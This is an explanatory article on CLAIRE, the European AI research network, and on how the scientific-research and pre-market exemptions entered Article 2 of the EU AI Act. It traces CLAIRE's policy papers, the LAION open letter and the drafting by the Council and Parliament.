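# CLAIRE and the scientific research exemption in the EU AI Act

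## What is CLAIRE, and why did the AI Act matter to research laboratories?

CLAIRE, the Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe, is a non-profit association of AI research groups under Belgian law. Since October 2024 it has used the acronym CAIRNE. It and many other organisations commented on the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, while the EU institutions were negotiating it between 2021 and 2024. The final Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, exempts AI that is solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing done before a system or model reaches the market. The European Commission's first draft, published in April 2021, had neither exemption, so laboratories had to work out from the definitions whether the law would apply to them.

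### A CERN for AI

Holger Hoos of Leiden University, Morten Irgens of Oslo Metropolitan University and Philipp Slusallek of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) started CLAIRE as a campaign. It launched on 18 June 2018, according to its *About* page, with a vision document that 600 senior researchers and other stakeholders had signed. That April, 25 European countries had signed a letter of intent to cooperate on AI, and the Commission had followed with a preliminary strategy. CLAIRE's signatories wanted European and national leaders to "drastically ramp up their support" for AI research and innovation, according to DFKI's launch press release, *600 Experts in Artificial Intelligence Sign a Letter Calling for European Action*.

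CLAIRE modelled its plan on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. In a short prospectus it proposed a network of laboratories across Europe, some of them acting as regional centres of excellence, and a central hub with a "Google-scale" data and computing centre. Scientists would visit the hub for limited periods, and it would have no permanent scientific staff, to avoid draining talent from the member laboratories. CLAIRE put the cost at about ten times that of a FET Flagship, the EU's largest kind of research project at the time, over at least ten years. A Flagship cost roughly a billion euros over a decade, so CLAIRE was asking for about a billion a year, which is close to CERN's annual budget. Hoos told Times Higher Education in February 2020 that the hub might host up to 800 researchers. Nobody has built it. Hoos and Irgens were still calling for it in early 2026 in *The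 European Commission is playing with words*, where they complained that the Commission had used the phrase "CERN for AI" for projects that bore little resemblance to CERN.

The network grew quickly. CLAIRE's *Updates* (2021), a running log of its activities, records that 117 research groups from 19 countries joined in a single week in December 2018. By June 2020 CLAIRE counted 375 groups with over 21,000 employees in 35 countries. A later, undated count gives over 400 groups and 24,000 employees in 37 countries, and the association's current count gives over 500 groups and 27,000 employees in 39. Individuals could also sign up as supporters. On 19 May 2024, two days before the AI Act's final vote, CLAIRE (2024) listed 2,370 supporters with doctoral-level expertise in AI. These are all CLAIRE's own figures, and the employee totals include the support staff of every member group. They show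 how many people CLAIRE could claim to represent, but not how many of them had read or approved a given policy paper.

CLAIRE became a legal entity on 31 January 2020, as an AISBL, the Belgian legal form for international non-profit associations. It sells no AI products or services. It represents its members' interests, organises collaborations and takes part in EU funding calls, which tied it closely to the Commission, whose draft AI Act it later criticised. In March 2020 the Commission chose five consortia to share 50 million euros for networks of AI research centres, and CLAIRE members coordinated four of them. In May 2021 CLAIRE co-founded Adra, an association for AI, data and robotics. A month later Adra signed a partnership with the Commission worth 2.6 billion euros, half of it public money. Less than seven weeks after that signing, CLAIRE announced that it had sent the Commission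 feedback on the draft AI Act, in which it criticised the draft's balance between regulation and innovation and said research funding was too low.

The three founders led CLAIRE throughout the negotiations. Hoos chaired the board and was director of research. Irgens was vice-chair for innovation and Slusallek vice-chair for strategy, as CLAIRE's *Board of Directors* page shows. The general assembly re-elected all three on 24 October 2022 for 2023 to 2026, with more than 80 voting representatives present, according to Humane Technology Lab's *CLAIRE has elected the Board of Directors for the 2023-2026 term* (2022). All three were also working scientists with posts elsewhere and could sign an open letter in their own names, so a letter signed by Hoos does not automatically represent CLAIRE's position.

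The association says it changed its name from CLAIRE to CAIRNE on its lawyers' advice, after using the acronym for five years and then learning that CLAIRE was a trademark. Its full legal name stayed the same. L3S, a research centre in Hanover that belongs to the network, dates the change to 1 October 2024, two months after the AI Act entered into force, so CLAIRE's papers from the negotiations use the old name.

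### How CLAIRE differs from ELLIS

People often confuse CLAIRE with ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems. The idea for ELLIS came first, and CLAIRE acknowledges it as an inspiration. ELLIS concentrates on machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, and related fields. CLAIRE's motto is excellence "across all of AI", so it also includes researchers who work on logic, planning, search or robotics.

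CLAIRE and ELLIS also disagreed about how a European institution should be organised. CLAIRE wanted a central hub on top of its network. Nuria Oliver, an ELLIS board member, told Times Higher Education that ELLIS preferred something closer to the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, which has sites in several countries. In 2019 they tried and failed to combine their bids for EU money. According to CLAIRE, the talks stalled over who would coordinate the project and whether it should have a visible focus on "human-centred, trustworthy AI". This is only CLAIRE's side, written for members who were asking what had gone wrong.

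The quarrel did not last, or at least did not prevent cooperation. In September 2020 CLAIRE, ELLIS and EurAI, the European association for AI, signed a joint letter against cuts to the EU research budget. All three were among the five founders of Adra, and in September 2021 Hoos accepted a German AI prize awarded jointly to CLAIRE and ELLIS. Many researchers support both, but the two organisations remain separate, so a demand by ELLIS is not evidence of what CLAIRE wanted.

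### The Commission's proposal

The European Commission's *Laying Down Harmonised Rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (21 April 2021) was a draft regulation, a law that applies directly in every member state. It defined AI broadly, with an annex that listed machine learning, logic-based and knowledge-based methods, statistical approaches, and search and optimisation. The definition covered nearly everything CLAIRE's members worked on and extended well beyond the field of ELLIS.

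How heavily the law would weigh on a system depended on its use. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, sort the rules into four levels of risk:

- Unacceptable risk: the draft banned two kinds of manipulative system, social scoring by or for public authorities, and, with exceptions, live remote biometric identification by the police in public places.
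- High risk: AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery, and AI for a list of sensitive uses, among them hiring, admission to education and policing. The provider had to meet a long series of requirements.
- Limited risk: a few duties of transparency, for example to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot.
- Minimal risk: everything else, with voluntary codes of conduct only.

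Most academic software would have fallen into the lowest risk category. A program that classifies galaxies, for example, would have carried no duties, no matter who built it or how widely they shared it.

Laboratories had reason to worry about the high-risk level. The provider of a high-risk system had to manage its risks throughout its life, meet standards for the quality of training and test data, write technical documentation, make the system log its own operation, give users instructions, and design it for human oversight, accuracy, robustness and security. The provider also needed a quality management system, meaning written procedures and named responsibilities for all of this. Before release, the provider had to put the system through a conformity assessment, the formal check that a product meets the legal requirements, then add a CE mark and, for most of the listed uses, register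 the system in an EU database. After release, the provider had to monitor the system and report serious incidents. Unlike a maker of medical devices, a university group whose main programmer leaves after finishing a doctorate usually lacks the staff for this work.

The draft AI Act's approach comes from product safety law. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius trace much of its wording to a 2008 EU decision that set a common framework for marketing products. Product safety laws impose duties when a product reaches its users, and the draft Act did the same through three definitions.

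A provider was any person or body, public authorities included, that built or commissioned an AI system in order to place it on the market, or put it into service, under its own name or brand. It made no difference whether anybody paid. Placing on the market meant making a system available in the EU for the first time, and "making available" meant supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, again for payment or free. Putting into service meant supplying a system for its intended purpose, either to a user for first use or for the provider's own use. (The "user" here was the organisation operating the system. The final Act uses the word "deployer" instead.)

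### Was there an exemption for research?

The proposal had no general exemption for scientific research, or for the universities and laboratories that do it. Article 2, which set the scope, excluded AI developed or used exclusively for military purposes, as well as foreign public authorities and international organisations acting under agreements on law enforcement. It also exempted products covered by certain older safety laws, such as those on aircraft and cars, from most of the new rules.

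Recital 16 did mention research. Recitals are the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law. They help courts interpret the articles but create no exemption on their own. In recital 16, the European Commission wrote that the ban on manipulative systems should not stifle "research for legitimate purposes", provided the research did not expose people to harm by using the system on them and followed recognised ethical standards. This could reassure a psychologist studying subliminal influence, but it didn't help a group working on high-risk systems, since it concerned only the ban.

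Arguably, research needed no exemption. If a provider's duties depend on placing a system on the market or putting it into service, the law does not apply to a group that only trains a model, measures its performance and publishes a paper. Recital 5 supports this reading, because it describes the draft as rules on "the placing on the market and putting into service of certain AI systems". But recital 1 gives the law's purpose as a uniform framework for the "development, marketing and use" of AI, and the European Commission's explanatory memorandum refers to mandatory requirements for design and development before a system goes on the market. A cautious university lawyer could worry from these passages that duties would begin in the laboratory.

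The first reading fits the wording of the definitions better, at least for work that ends with a paper, but a good deal of university work continues beyond that.

### How a university could become a provider

If a computer science department trained a model to rank applicants for its degree courses and the admissions office started using it, the university would have been both a provider, with all the duties above, and a user. It would have developed the system and put it into service for its own use, and deciding who gets into a university was on the list of high-risk uses. The university would have had these duties even if no money changed hands and nobody outside it ever saw the software. The condition of commercial activity applied to placing a system on the market, not to putting one into service.

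Free release is harder to judge. A group that uploads a trained model to a public repository could still be covered, since supply "free of charge" could count. The commercial activity condition might exempt the group, but the draft did not define commercial activity. A publicly funded team with no customers probably falls outside it, but a team that releases the same model as part of a project with an industrial partner, or sells support for it, may not. Much would also depend on the intended purpose, which the provider sets through its instructions and descriptions. The same language model could be free of high-risk duties as a general research tool but subject to them if the provider presents it as a way to screen job applications.

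Trials with real people raised another difficulty. A group that has built a system to warn of seizures will at some point want to try it on patients, and the draft's definitions did not make clear whether that was still testing or already first use for the intended purpose. The draft did provide for regulatory sandboxes, in which developers could test systems under an authority's supervision, but a laboratory could use one only if one was available and the laboratory was admitted to it.

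Transfer to a company is simpler. If a spin-off takes over a prototype and sells it under its own name, the spin-off is the provider, but the university may be the provider if the product carries the university's name.

### From proposal to law

Only the European Commission can propose an EU law of this kind. The proposal then goes to the European Parliament, whose members are directly elected, and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states. Each works out its own amendments. Negotiators from both then meet with the Commission in closed talks, called the trilogue, to agree on one text, which Parliament and the Council must each adopt before it becomes law.

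The European Commission consulted widely before proposing the Act. It reports that its February 2020 white paper on AI drew 1,215 contributions, 152 of them from academic and research institutions. After the proposal, organisations could comment again and lobby Parliament and the Council separately. In the Council, the member state holding the rotating presidency redrafted the text and sent its versions to the other governments. The Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text* of 29 November 2021 was one of these versions.

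| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission publishes its proposal |
| 29 November 2021 | The Council presidency circulates a compromise text |
| 6 December 2022 | The Council agrees its position |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position, and the trilogue begins |
| 8–9 December 2023 | The negotiators reach a political agreement |
| 13 March 2024 | Parliament approves the final text |
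| 21 May 2024 | The Council approves it |
| 12 July 2024 | The Act appears in the EU's Official Journal |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |

An exemption for research could enter the Act through the Council's text, Parliament's text, or the trilogue. The Council and Parliament published their positions, so anyone can compare them. The trilogue took place behind closed doors, so the reasons for changes the negotiators made there are much harder to recover.

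## What did CLAIRE ask the lawmakers for?

CLAIRE mostly asked the EU to spend more on AI research, and did so in each of its main papers between 2020 and 2023. It also supported regulating AI by risk and criticised the Commission's draft of the AI Act. There is no record of it asking for a scientific research exemption. The main doubt concerns its 2021 feedback on the draft, because CLAIRE's summary gives the number of recommendations but doesn't list them.

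### The White Paper response of 2020

The Commission's white paper of February 2020 set out plans for funding AI and outlined plans for regulating it. CLAIRE welcomed it a day later in a press release, DFKI's *CLAIRE, the world's largest network for artificial intelligence research, welcomes new EU*. In the release, Jeroen van den Hoven of Delft University of Technology, one of CLAIRE's experts on the ethics and law of AI, agreed with the risk-based approach, in which the rules get stricter as the use of AI gets more dangerous. He also liked that the framework left room for later changes in the technology. Irgens wanted more short-term action to keep up with other major players.

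CLAIRE's detailed response followed in June. *CLAIRE endorses EU plan for AI and makes 10 key recommendations* (2020) lists all ten. It was published by AIhub, a news site about AI research that CLAIRE helped become a charity. The first recommendation was to match the push for regulation with "swift and substantial investment into AI research", including curiosity-driven basic research. CLAIRE argued that Europe cannot lead in regulating AI without leading in AI, or lead in applications without leading in basic research. Most of the other recommendations also concerned how to spend money and build up an industry: streamlining grants, favouring researchers with a record of excellence or clear potential, making room for private capital, and choosing the site of the new central hub by politically neutral criteria.

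Only two of the ten requests closely concern the wording of a future law. In the third, CLAIRE asked for a definition that separates AI from other kinds of advanced computation. Its test was whether a system shows key aspects of behaviour considered intelligent in humans. It warned that a non-standard definition could cause both funding and regulation to miss what people commonly understand as AI.

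Ten months later, the Commission's draft instead defined AI so broadly that it could cover a hospital's regression model for predicting readmissions. CLAIRE's definition would probably have excluded some ordinary statistical software from the law. That would have helped the laboratories that write such software, but it would have done little for CLAIRE's own members, whose work is AI under almost any definition.

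The ninth recommendation was to apply two decades of experience with privacy and safety by design to "Ethics by Design", in which developers build ethical requirements into a system from the start. CLAIRE wanted standards, metrics, legislation, and institutions for auditing, monitoring, inspection and certification. Much of this resembles what the draft Act later required of providers of high-risk systems. CLAIRE did not ask in this recommendation for university laboratories to be exempt from inspection. But no draft law existed yet in June 2020, and AIhub notes that the full response contains specific recommendations beyond the ten.

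CLAIRE also encouraged its members and supporters to answer a Commission consultation survey on AI, and later submitted six recommendations of its own, which it describes as "funding priorities and considerations".

### The 2021 feedback on the draft Act

The public consultation on the draft closed on 8 August 2021. CLAIRE's feedback covered both the draft Act and the revised coordinated plan on AI, the Commission's programme for investment and policy across the member states. It contained 5 major issues, 12 specific concerns and 14 recommendations.

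In its summary, CLAIRE supported the aim of protecting citizens' rights well while making investment and innovation easier, but found that the Commission's initiatives, taken together, did not achieve this balance. It considered the draft Act well intended, but wrote that the draft "does not achieve the intended upsides, while creating downsides of serious concern". It judged the coordinated plan's goals worthwhile and achievable, but found that the plan had too little funding and the wrong range of mechanisms to make Europe a leader. It saw a major risk that the plan would leave Europe further behind.

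The complaint about balance concerns the Act and the plan together, so the Commission could have answered part of it by raising the budget without changing the Act. The remark about downsides is a criticism of the legal text, but the summary doesn't list the downsides. The burden on laboratories may have been one of them. Although this is still a guess, the definition of AI was very likely another, since CLAIRE says the feedback builds on its White Paper response and the Commission had ignored that response's advice on the definition. Establishing whether CLAIRE demanded a research exemption in 2021 requires the text of the fourteen recommendations.

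The press coverage doesn't supply the missing detail. Science|Business, a news service on research policy, ran an article that September about researchers' trust in the EU, which repeated CLAIRE's line about upsides and downsides. In it, Hoos said that EU policymaking was slower than in the United States and China but took in "more voices, and more perspectives". The article also mentioned a survey that CLAIRE had published, in which around three quarters of respondents agreed with the risk-based approach. Respondents were split on whether it would make AI transparent or protect people from mass surveillance, social scoring and manipulation. The article reported no doubts from the survey about the burden on laboratories.

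Two other people in the same article raised concerns on behalf of researchers, but neither was speaking for CLAIRE. Markus Anderljung of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI had spoken to AI researchers who thought parts of the draft "naive and impossible". His example was the requirement that training data be relevant, representative, free of errors and complete, which no real dataset is. Andrea Renda, a member of the Commission's expert group on AI, worried that the planned European AI board would include only member states' representatives and leave little space for the research community. These objections are sensible, and CLAIRE may well have shared them.

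### The LAION letter of April 2023

By spring 2023 ChatGPT had changed the debate, and the European Parliament was preparing new rules for foundation models, the large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. LAION, a German non-profit that publishes open datasets for training AI, objected in a letter. It sent the letter to about nine members of the Parliament on 28 April 2023, according to Hahn's report for the technology site Heise, *Top researchers on the AI Act*.

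LAION's *An Open Letter to the European Parliament* makes three requests:

- **Let open-source research and development comply.** The Act should distinguish models that a company offers as a closed service, such as GPT-4, from models released openly with their code and data. "Where appropriate", it should exempt open models from rules meant for closed services.
- **Make the duties proportional to risk.** The Act should not treat every foundation model as high-risk, because that could make small, specialised or local models impossible to release. Parliament should also reconsider the term "general purpose AI", which LAION called vague.
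- **Build public research facilities.** The EU should set up large supercomputing centres where researchers can study open foundation models, and where the most dangerous systems can go through tests under strict security.

The warning about academic freedom is part of the argument for the first two requests. Researchers who can download a model along with its data and code can audit its performance, study its inner workings and look for risks. LAION argued that if every foundation model had to meet the duties for high-risk systems, open development in Europe could become "difficult or impossible", and large firms with closed models would become the gatekeepers. It warned that the rules could then "limit academic freedom", because European researchers could no longer study models of public significance.

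This chain of events is plausible, but the draft did not forbid anyone to study a model, so research would suffer only if the duties led developers to stop building or releasing open models. The letter contains no estimate of what compliance would cost them. LAION had a stronger case against the vague definition. Jenia Jitsev, its scientific director, told Hahn that a large part of existing AI, including ordinary image analysis and language modelling, already counted as general-purpose under the draft.

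LAION's first request is the closest thing to a research exemption that any of CLAIRE's leaders is known to have signed. But it depends on how a developer releases a model, while a scientific research exemption depends on what the model is for. A company that publishes its model openly to win customers could benefit from LAION's request, while a university group that keeps its model private, perhaps because it was trained on medical records, would not.

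Hahn also writes that the first draft of the Act exempted research and open source. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 exempted neither, so Hahn must either mean a later version or be mistaken.

### Who signed it?

LAION's list of supporters starts with two organisations, ELLIS and the German AI Association, which represents more than 400 companies. CLAIRE is not on the list as an organisation. The individual supporters include Bernhard Schölkopf of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Antonio Krüger, the head of DFKI, and Robin Rombach, who co-developed the image generator Stable Diffusion.

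Hoos, who chaired CLAIRE's board, signed with his professorships at Aachen and Leiden and did not mention CLAIRE. Irgens signed as vice rector of Kristiania, a Norwegian university institution, and as "co-founder and board member" of CLAIRE, Adra and the Norwegian research consortium NORA. Slusallek's name does not appear.

The affiliations in Irgens's entry identify the signatory and don't show that CLAIRE backed the letter. If they committed the organisations named, Irgens would also have committed Adra, the Commission's own partner. LAION let organisations sign, and ELLIS did. CLAIRE may have declined, been too slow to consult its members, or never received an invitation. The letter is good evidence of what two of CLAIRE's three founders thought in April 2023, but weak evidence of what the association thought.

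A few weeks earlier, Hoos had signed a very different letter, in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, called for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In the Humboldt Foundation interview *Europe must invest in AI*, Hoos said the pause would help people understand the weaknesses of current systems and work out "what regulations we need to minimise risks". He expected the EU to finish the AI Act that year. It is somewhat ironic that Hoos signed both letters, since LAION's co-founder Christoph Schuhmann told Hahn that the institute's Max Tegmark was the source of the general-purpose category and of the proposal to class it as high-risk.

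But the two positions are compatible. Hoos wanted both rules for powerful systems and a public alternative to the companies that build them. He told the Humboldt Foundation that a European AI centre would cost about 10 billion euros and that AI was "too important to leave it to industry alone". LAION's third request, for public computing facilities, came closest to what CLAIRE had been demanding since 2018. It was also worded loosely enough to suit ELLIS, which still preferred several sites to one.

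### CLAIRE's own statements during the negotiations

CLAIRE's list of top news has only one entry dated 2022, the year the Council settled its position. That entry is about a memorandum of understanding with euRobotics, the European robotics association. CLAIRE's next known statement on AI policy, *AI made in Europe* (2023), is dated 26 June 2023, twelve days after Parliament adopted its position. Hoos and Irgens prepared it with Slusallek and four others, and this time they wrote explicitly on CLAIRE's behalf.

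CLAIRE's statement is fairly favourable to the AI Act. It says that regulation is "likely to succeed, at least to some measure" in protecting people and organisations from harmful uses of AI, while investment "has mostly failed" because the EU spread its money over a great many modest projects and hoped that coordination would give them the effect of a large one. One of its headline points is that "regulation without innovation will fail". In context, this means that regulation alone will not solve Europe's dependence on AI made elsewhere. CLAIRE was not claiming here that the Act would damage research.

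CLAIRE again asked for money and leadership, and did not ask for any amendment to the Act. It wanted a CERN for AI with publicly owned computing infrastructure. It compared the situation to the 1990s, when a public effort kept the company Celera Genomics from being the only one to sequence the human genome. It also asked for long-term funding for the existing research networks, immediate investment in language processing and generative AI, European Research Council grants for individual AI researchers, and top-level leadership on AI inside the Commission.

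This silence is more significant than the one in 2020, because negotiators were now working on a legal text and the two main writers had signed LAION's letter only two months before. If CLAIRE had wanted to demand an exemption for research or open-source models in its own name, this was an obvious place to do it. But both the Council's and Parliament's texts already contained a research exemption, so CLAIRE may have seen no need to ask for one.

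On 7 November 2023, a month before the political agreement, CLAIRE and euRobotics' *Moonshot in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) proposed giving Europeans trustworthy alternatives to foreign generative AI by the end of the decade. It was estimated to cost roughly 100 billion euros of public money from 2024 to 2029, or about 16.7 billion a year, twelve times CERN's budget. The original 2018 plan came to about one billion a year. The proposal relies on the EU's seven criteria for trustworthy AI but doesn't mention the AI Act or any exemption from it. Hoos spoke for this proposal as chair of CLAIRE's board in AIhub's *CLAIRE and euRobotics join forces on European AI “moonshot” proposal* (2023).

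We found no CLAIRE statement on the trilogue or the final text. CLAIRE's top news list mentions neither, but the list is incomplete, as it also omits the moonshot proposal. CLAIRE could also have lobbied by letter or in meetings without publishing anything.

### Would the duties have harmed research?

Others argued more clearly that the law would burden universities. Hommerson, an official at Eindhoven University of Technology, visited the European Parliament in February 2023 and asked it to exempt research completely. In the university's *Finding the balance between ethics and innovation in AI*, she accepts that a university has responsibilities when its research ends up in products, but says that facing the same regulations as a company would be "far too onerous on us".

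Hovy (2023) was more optimistic in *What does the EU AI Act mean for Research?*, written for Bocconi University's policy institute in Milan two weeks after the political agreement. He granted that more paperwork might make Europe less appealing to AI researchers, but expected better documentation to make research more thorough and perhaps more meaningful. Many fields had already begun to improve their documentation voluntarily, with data statements (descriptions of a dataset and its origins), model cards (short reports on what a model does and where it fails) and ethics sections in papers. He also thought the Act could bring in research funding, create demand for new methods of meeting its standards, and raise public trust in AI.

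Hovy is persuasive about documentation. A group that has to write down where its data came from will sometimes discover that the data are bad, and other groups can then check or reuse the work. But a model card is a short document that the researchers write themselves. The provider of a high-risk system also needs a quality management system, a conformity assessment and monitoring after release, and it is hard to see how a CE mark would improve an experiment. Hovy's argument supports a few of the duties but does not answer Hommerson's objection to the rest.

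He also notes that the Act makes exceptions for research, which is in tension with his expectation that it will hold researchers accountable. If the exceptions work, the Act's duties will reach most research only indirectly, for instance when a funder or journal copies its standards or when a project becomes a product. Both sides were making predictions, since neither his essay nor the LAION letter contains measurements.

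Hovy had one complaint, which he called the main criticism from academics. The Act uses the amount of computation as a sign that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". He thought this was a poor measure because researchers keep getting the same results with less computation. The EU can revise the threshold, but he expected it would have to keep catching up as methods improved.

CLAIRE and Hovy may have had similar views on documentation. CLAIRE had asked for standards, auditing and certification in 2020, before there was a draft of the Act.

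## How did the research exemptions get into Article 2, and do they match what was asked?

The Council wrote the scientific research exemption, Article 2(6), in November 2021, and its wording barely changed afterwards. The Council also wrote the first version of the pre-market exemption, Article 2(8), but most of its final wording comes from Parliament's position of June 2023. Belgium had asked for a research exclusion a few weeks before the Council's first draft. The universities whose requests are on record made them after that draft was written.

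### The Council's first draft

In October 2021 Slovenia, which held the presidency of the Council of the European Union, asked the other member states for written comments on the first 29 articles of the Commission's proposal. Eighteen replied. The Council's progress report of 22 November 2021 cites those replies and discussions inside the Council as the basis for a partial redraft, and describes AI used solely for research and development as outside the law's scope.

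The Council of the European Union's compromise text of 29 November added two paragraphs to Article 2. Paragraph 6 excluded AI systems, "including their output", if they were "specifically developed and put into service" with scientific research and development as their "sole purpose". Paragraph 7 excluded research and development activity, but only "in so far as such activity does not lead to or entail" the marketing of an AI system or its entry into service. A new recital, 12a, gave respect for "freedom of science" as the reason.

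The condition in paragraph 7 was awkward because it made the legal status of research depend on how the research turned out. If a group studied tumour detection for three years and then licensed its program to a manufacturer, the research would have led to a product. On a strict reading, the law could then have applied to the three years of research as well as to the product. The group could not have known this when it started. Recital 12a made matters worse for applied researchers by stating that the law should apply to product-oriented research insofar as that research led to a release.

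By December 2022 the Council had dropped the condition. Its general approach, the position the governments adopted unanimously, kept paragraph 6 as it was and shortened the other paragraph to a statement that the law "shall not apply to any research and development activity regarding AI systems". This was the broadest protection for research in any of the main drafts.

### Parliament's version

Parliament's industry and research committee had meanwhile prepared its own amendments, with Eva Maydell as the responsible member. The European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy* (2022), dated 14 June, contains both exemptions in nearly the same words the Council had used seven months earlier. The committee almost certainly worked from the Council's draft, since the phrase "lead to or entail placing" appears in both texts and the committee's recital 12a repeats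 whole sentences from the Council's text.

It added two restrictions. Research activities were not to violate the fundamental rights of the people affected, and the sole-purpose exemption would cover only scientific research "in the general interest of the Union". The second restriction was later dropped. It could have caused trouble, because someone would have had to decide whether a given project, such as a model of Etruscan grammar, served that interest.

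The committee's opinion was advice to the two committees in charge of the law, and the position that Parliament adopted on 14 June 2023 departed from it. Parliament's text had no sole-purpose exemption in its articles and mentioned one only in recital 2f, as shown in Digital Watch's comparison of the competing drafts, *EU AI Act* (2023). A laboratory that had put a research system into regular use would have been in a weak position under Parliament's version, with only a recital to rely on.

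Parliament wrote a new exemption for research as an activity. The law would not apply to research, testing and development on a system "prior to this system being placed on the market or put into service". Researchers would have to respect fundamental rights and EU law, and the exemption would not cover testing in real-world conditions. Parliament also wanted to let the Commission adopt delegated acts, which fill in a law's details, to prevent abuse of the exemption. Presumably it feared that companies would relabel product development as research.

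Replacing "in so far as such activity does not lead to" with "prior to" solves the problem of the tumour program. Research done before a release stays exempt whatever happens later, and the duties begin with the release.

### What the negotiators agreed

The institutions negotiated over the two positions in the trilogue. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) is a note that the presidency prepared on 24 November for the member states' ambassadors. It sets out the Commission's, Parliament's and the Council's texts in columns beside the draft agreement, so readers can tell fairly exactly who supplied what.

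Parliament's column has no text on the sole-purpose exemption. The draft agreement takes the Council's sentence and adds "and models", so that the exemption covers AI models as well as systems. This mattered because the Act was about to include separate duties for general-purpose models. Without the addition, a laboratory that trained a large language model purely for research might have been exempt from the rules on systems but still had to meet the rules on models.

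The table misleadingly lists the Council as the origin of the agreed text on the pre-market exemption. The Council's version was the single unqualified sentence of 2022, while the agreed text includes Parliament's reference to testing, the words "prior to", the requirement to follow EU law and the exclusion of real-world testing. Perhaps the officials classified the row that way because they had put Parliament's words into the Council's paragraph. The negotiators did drop parts of Parliament's version: the separate condition about fundamental rights, the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts, and a task for the planned AI Office to issue guidance on research. Dropping the fundamental rights condition probably changed little, because researchers still have to obey EU law on data protection and discrimination.

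Neither exemption seems to have been a major point of dispute at the end of the negotiations. The negotiators had failed to agree on the law's scope on 2 and 3 October 2023, but by 24 November the presidency had marked both research paragraphs green, meaning the text was ready for confirmation. Neither was among the twelve topics left for the political meeting of 6 December. The table does not record why either side gave way.

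### What the two exemptions cover

Article 2(6) protects a system or model because of what it is for. Several parts of the sentence limit it:

- **"Specifically developed"** excludes general tools that happen to be useful in a laboratory. Recital 25, reproduced in the AI Act Explorer, an online edition of the law, states that any other AI system used to conduct research remains subject to the Act. If a hospital's researchers use a commercial diagnostic program in a study, its manufacturer keeps all of its duties.
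- **"Put into service"** means that the exemption can continue after the laboratory starts using the system in earnest. The sentence does not mention placing on the market, so it is less clear what happens when a developer supplies research software to others.
- **"Sole purpose"** rules out a second use. Education researchers who build a program that grades essays, in order to study how people learn to write, are exempt for as long as they use it only for that. If their department also uses it to mark real exams, the exemption no longer applies.
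- **"Including their output"** extends the exemption to the predictions, texts or decisions that the system produces. The Council probably added this because the Act can also apply to providers and users outside the EU when somebody uses their system's output inside it.

Article 2(6) does not require the developer to be a university, so a company's laboratory can rely on it for a system whose only purpose is science. A university cannot use the exemption for a system that helps run the university.

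Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of any kind, including a company's work on a product it intends to sell. The exemption ends when somebody first places the system or model on the market or puts it into service, whichever happens sooner. Putting it into service includes an organisation's own first use. Both exemptions apply to the essay grader while the researchers are building and testing it. Once they begin to use it routinely in their studies, only Article 2(6) applies.

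Recital 25 reverses what recital 12a had said about product-oriented research. It says the Act should also not apply to this research before the product is released. Once the research results in a system that is on the market or in service, that system must comply with the Act if it falls within the Act's scope.

Article 2(8) does not exempt tests in real-world conditions, meaning tests outside a laboratory or simulation. The group with the seizure warning system therefore cannot use this exemption for a trial on patients. The Act does not ban such tests, but Article 60 sets rules for testing high-risk systems in real-world conditions outside a regulatory sandbox. Those rules go back to the Council's 2022 position, and in November 2023 the presidency was still asking governments to accept more safeguards to win Parliament's agreement. Under one of them, if asking for consent would defeat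 a police test, the test would not be allowed to affect the person negatively and the developer would have to delete the data afterwards. The Council had proposed such rules itself, so it probably never meant its flat exemption of 2022 to leave trials on the public unregulated.

Recital 25 also states that all research should follow recognised ethical and professional standards, but this is not binding. Article 2(8) requires only compliance with applicable EU law, and Article 2(6) has no such condition.

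### The open-source exemption

Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, which let anyone use, change and share the software. The exemption came from Parliament, whose June 2023 position exempted open-source "AI components". The Council had not proposed one. Unlike the research exemptions, this one was still unsettled in late November 2023, when the presidency was considering "widely available" components as an alternative to open-source ones.

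The exemption does not cover systems that are placed on the market or put into service as high-risk systems, that fall under one of the bans, or that are subject to the transparency duties, such as those for chatbots. Most other systems carry few duties anyway, so the exemption does little to reduce developers' obligations.

Open general-purpose models get a separate, partial exemption. The day after Parliament approved the Act, the licensing organisation Creative Commons explained in *EU adopts landmark Artificial Intelligence Act* that developers of these models are exempt from the detailed transparency requirements but must still have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training content. It welcomed the exclusions but complained that the meaning of "open" in the law was ambiguous.

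LAION's open letter, which two of CLAIRE's founders signed, asked for exemptions for open models where appropriate. It reached members of Parliament 47 days before the vote. The final Act gives LAION part of what it wanted, but the dates alone cannot show that the letter caused this. Parliament's position was nearly complete by late April, and an exemption for open-source software was an obvious request for many others to make.

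### Who asked for the research exemptions?

The best-documented request came from the Belgian government, whose comments on the proposal appear in the Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a working paper of 3 November. Belgium wanted a sentence in Article 2 to exclude research activities in relation to AI. It argued that "research activities are not in the scope of the regulation" already, and that the text should make this explicit. It also wanted to delete the last sentence of recital 16, which protected some research on manipulative AI. Deleting it could still help research, because a special protection for one kind of research could imply that the law covered all the others.

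The presidency made both changes before the end of the month, in a compromise text that excluded research and removed the sentence from recital 16. Since the presidency also credited the governments' written comments, this is good evidence that Belgium, alone or with other governments, prompted the changes. The evidence that Belgium supplied the exact wording is weaker, because it asked for an exclusion of research activities and never used the phrase "sole purpose", which may have come from another government or the presidency's own officials.

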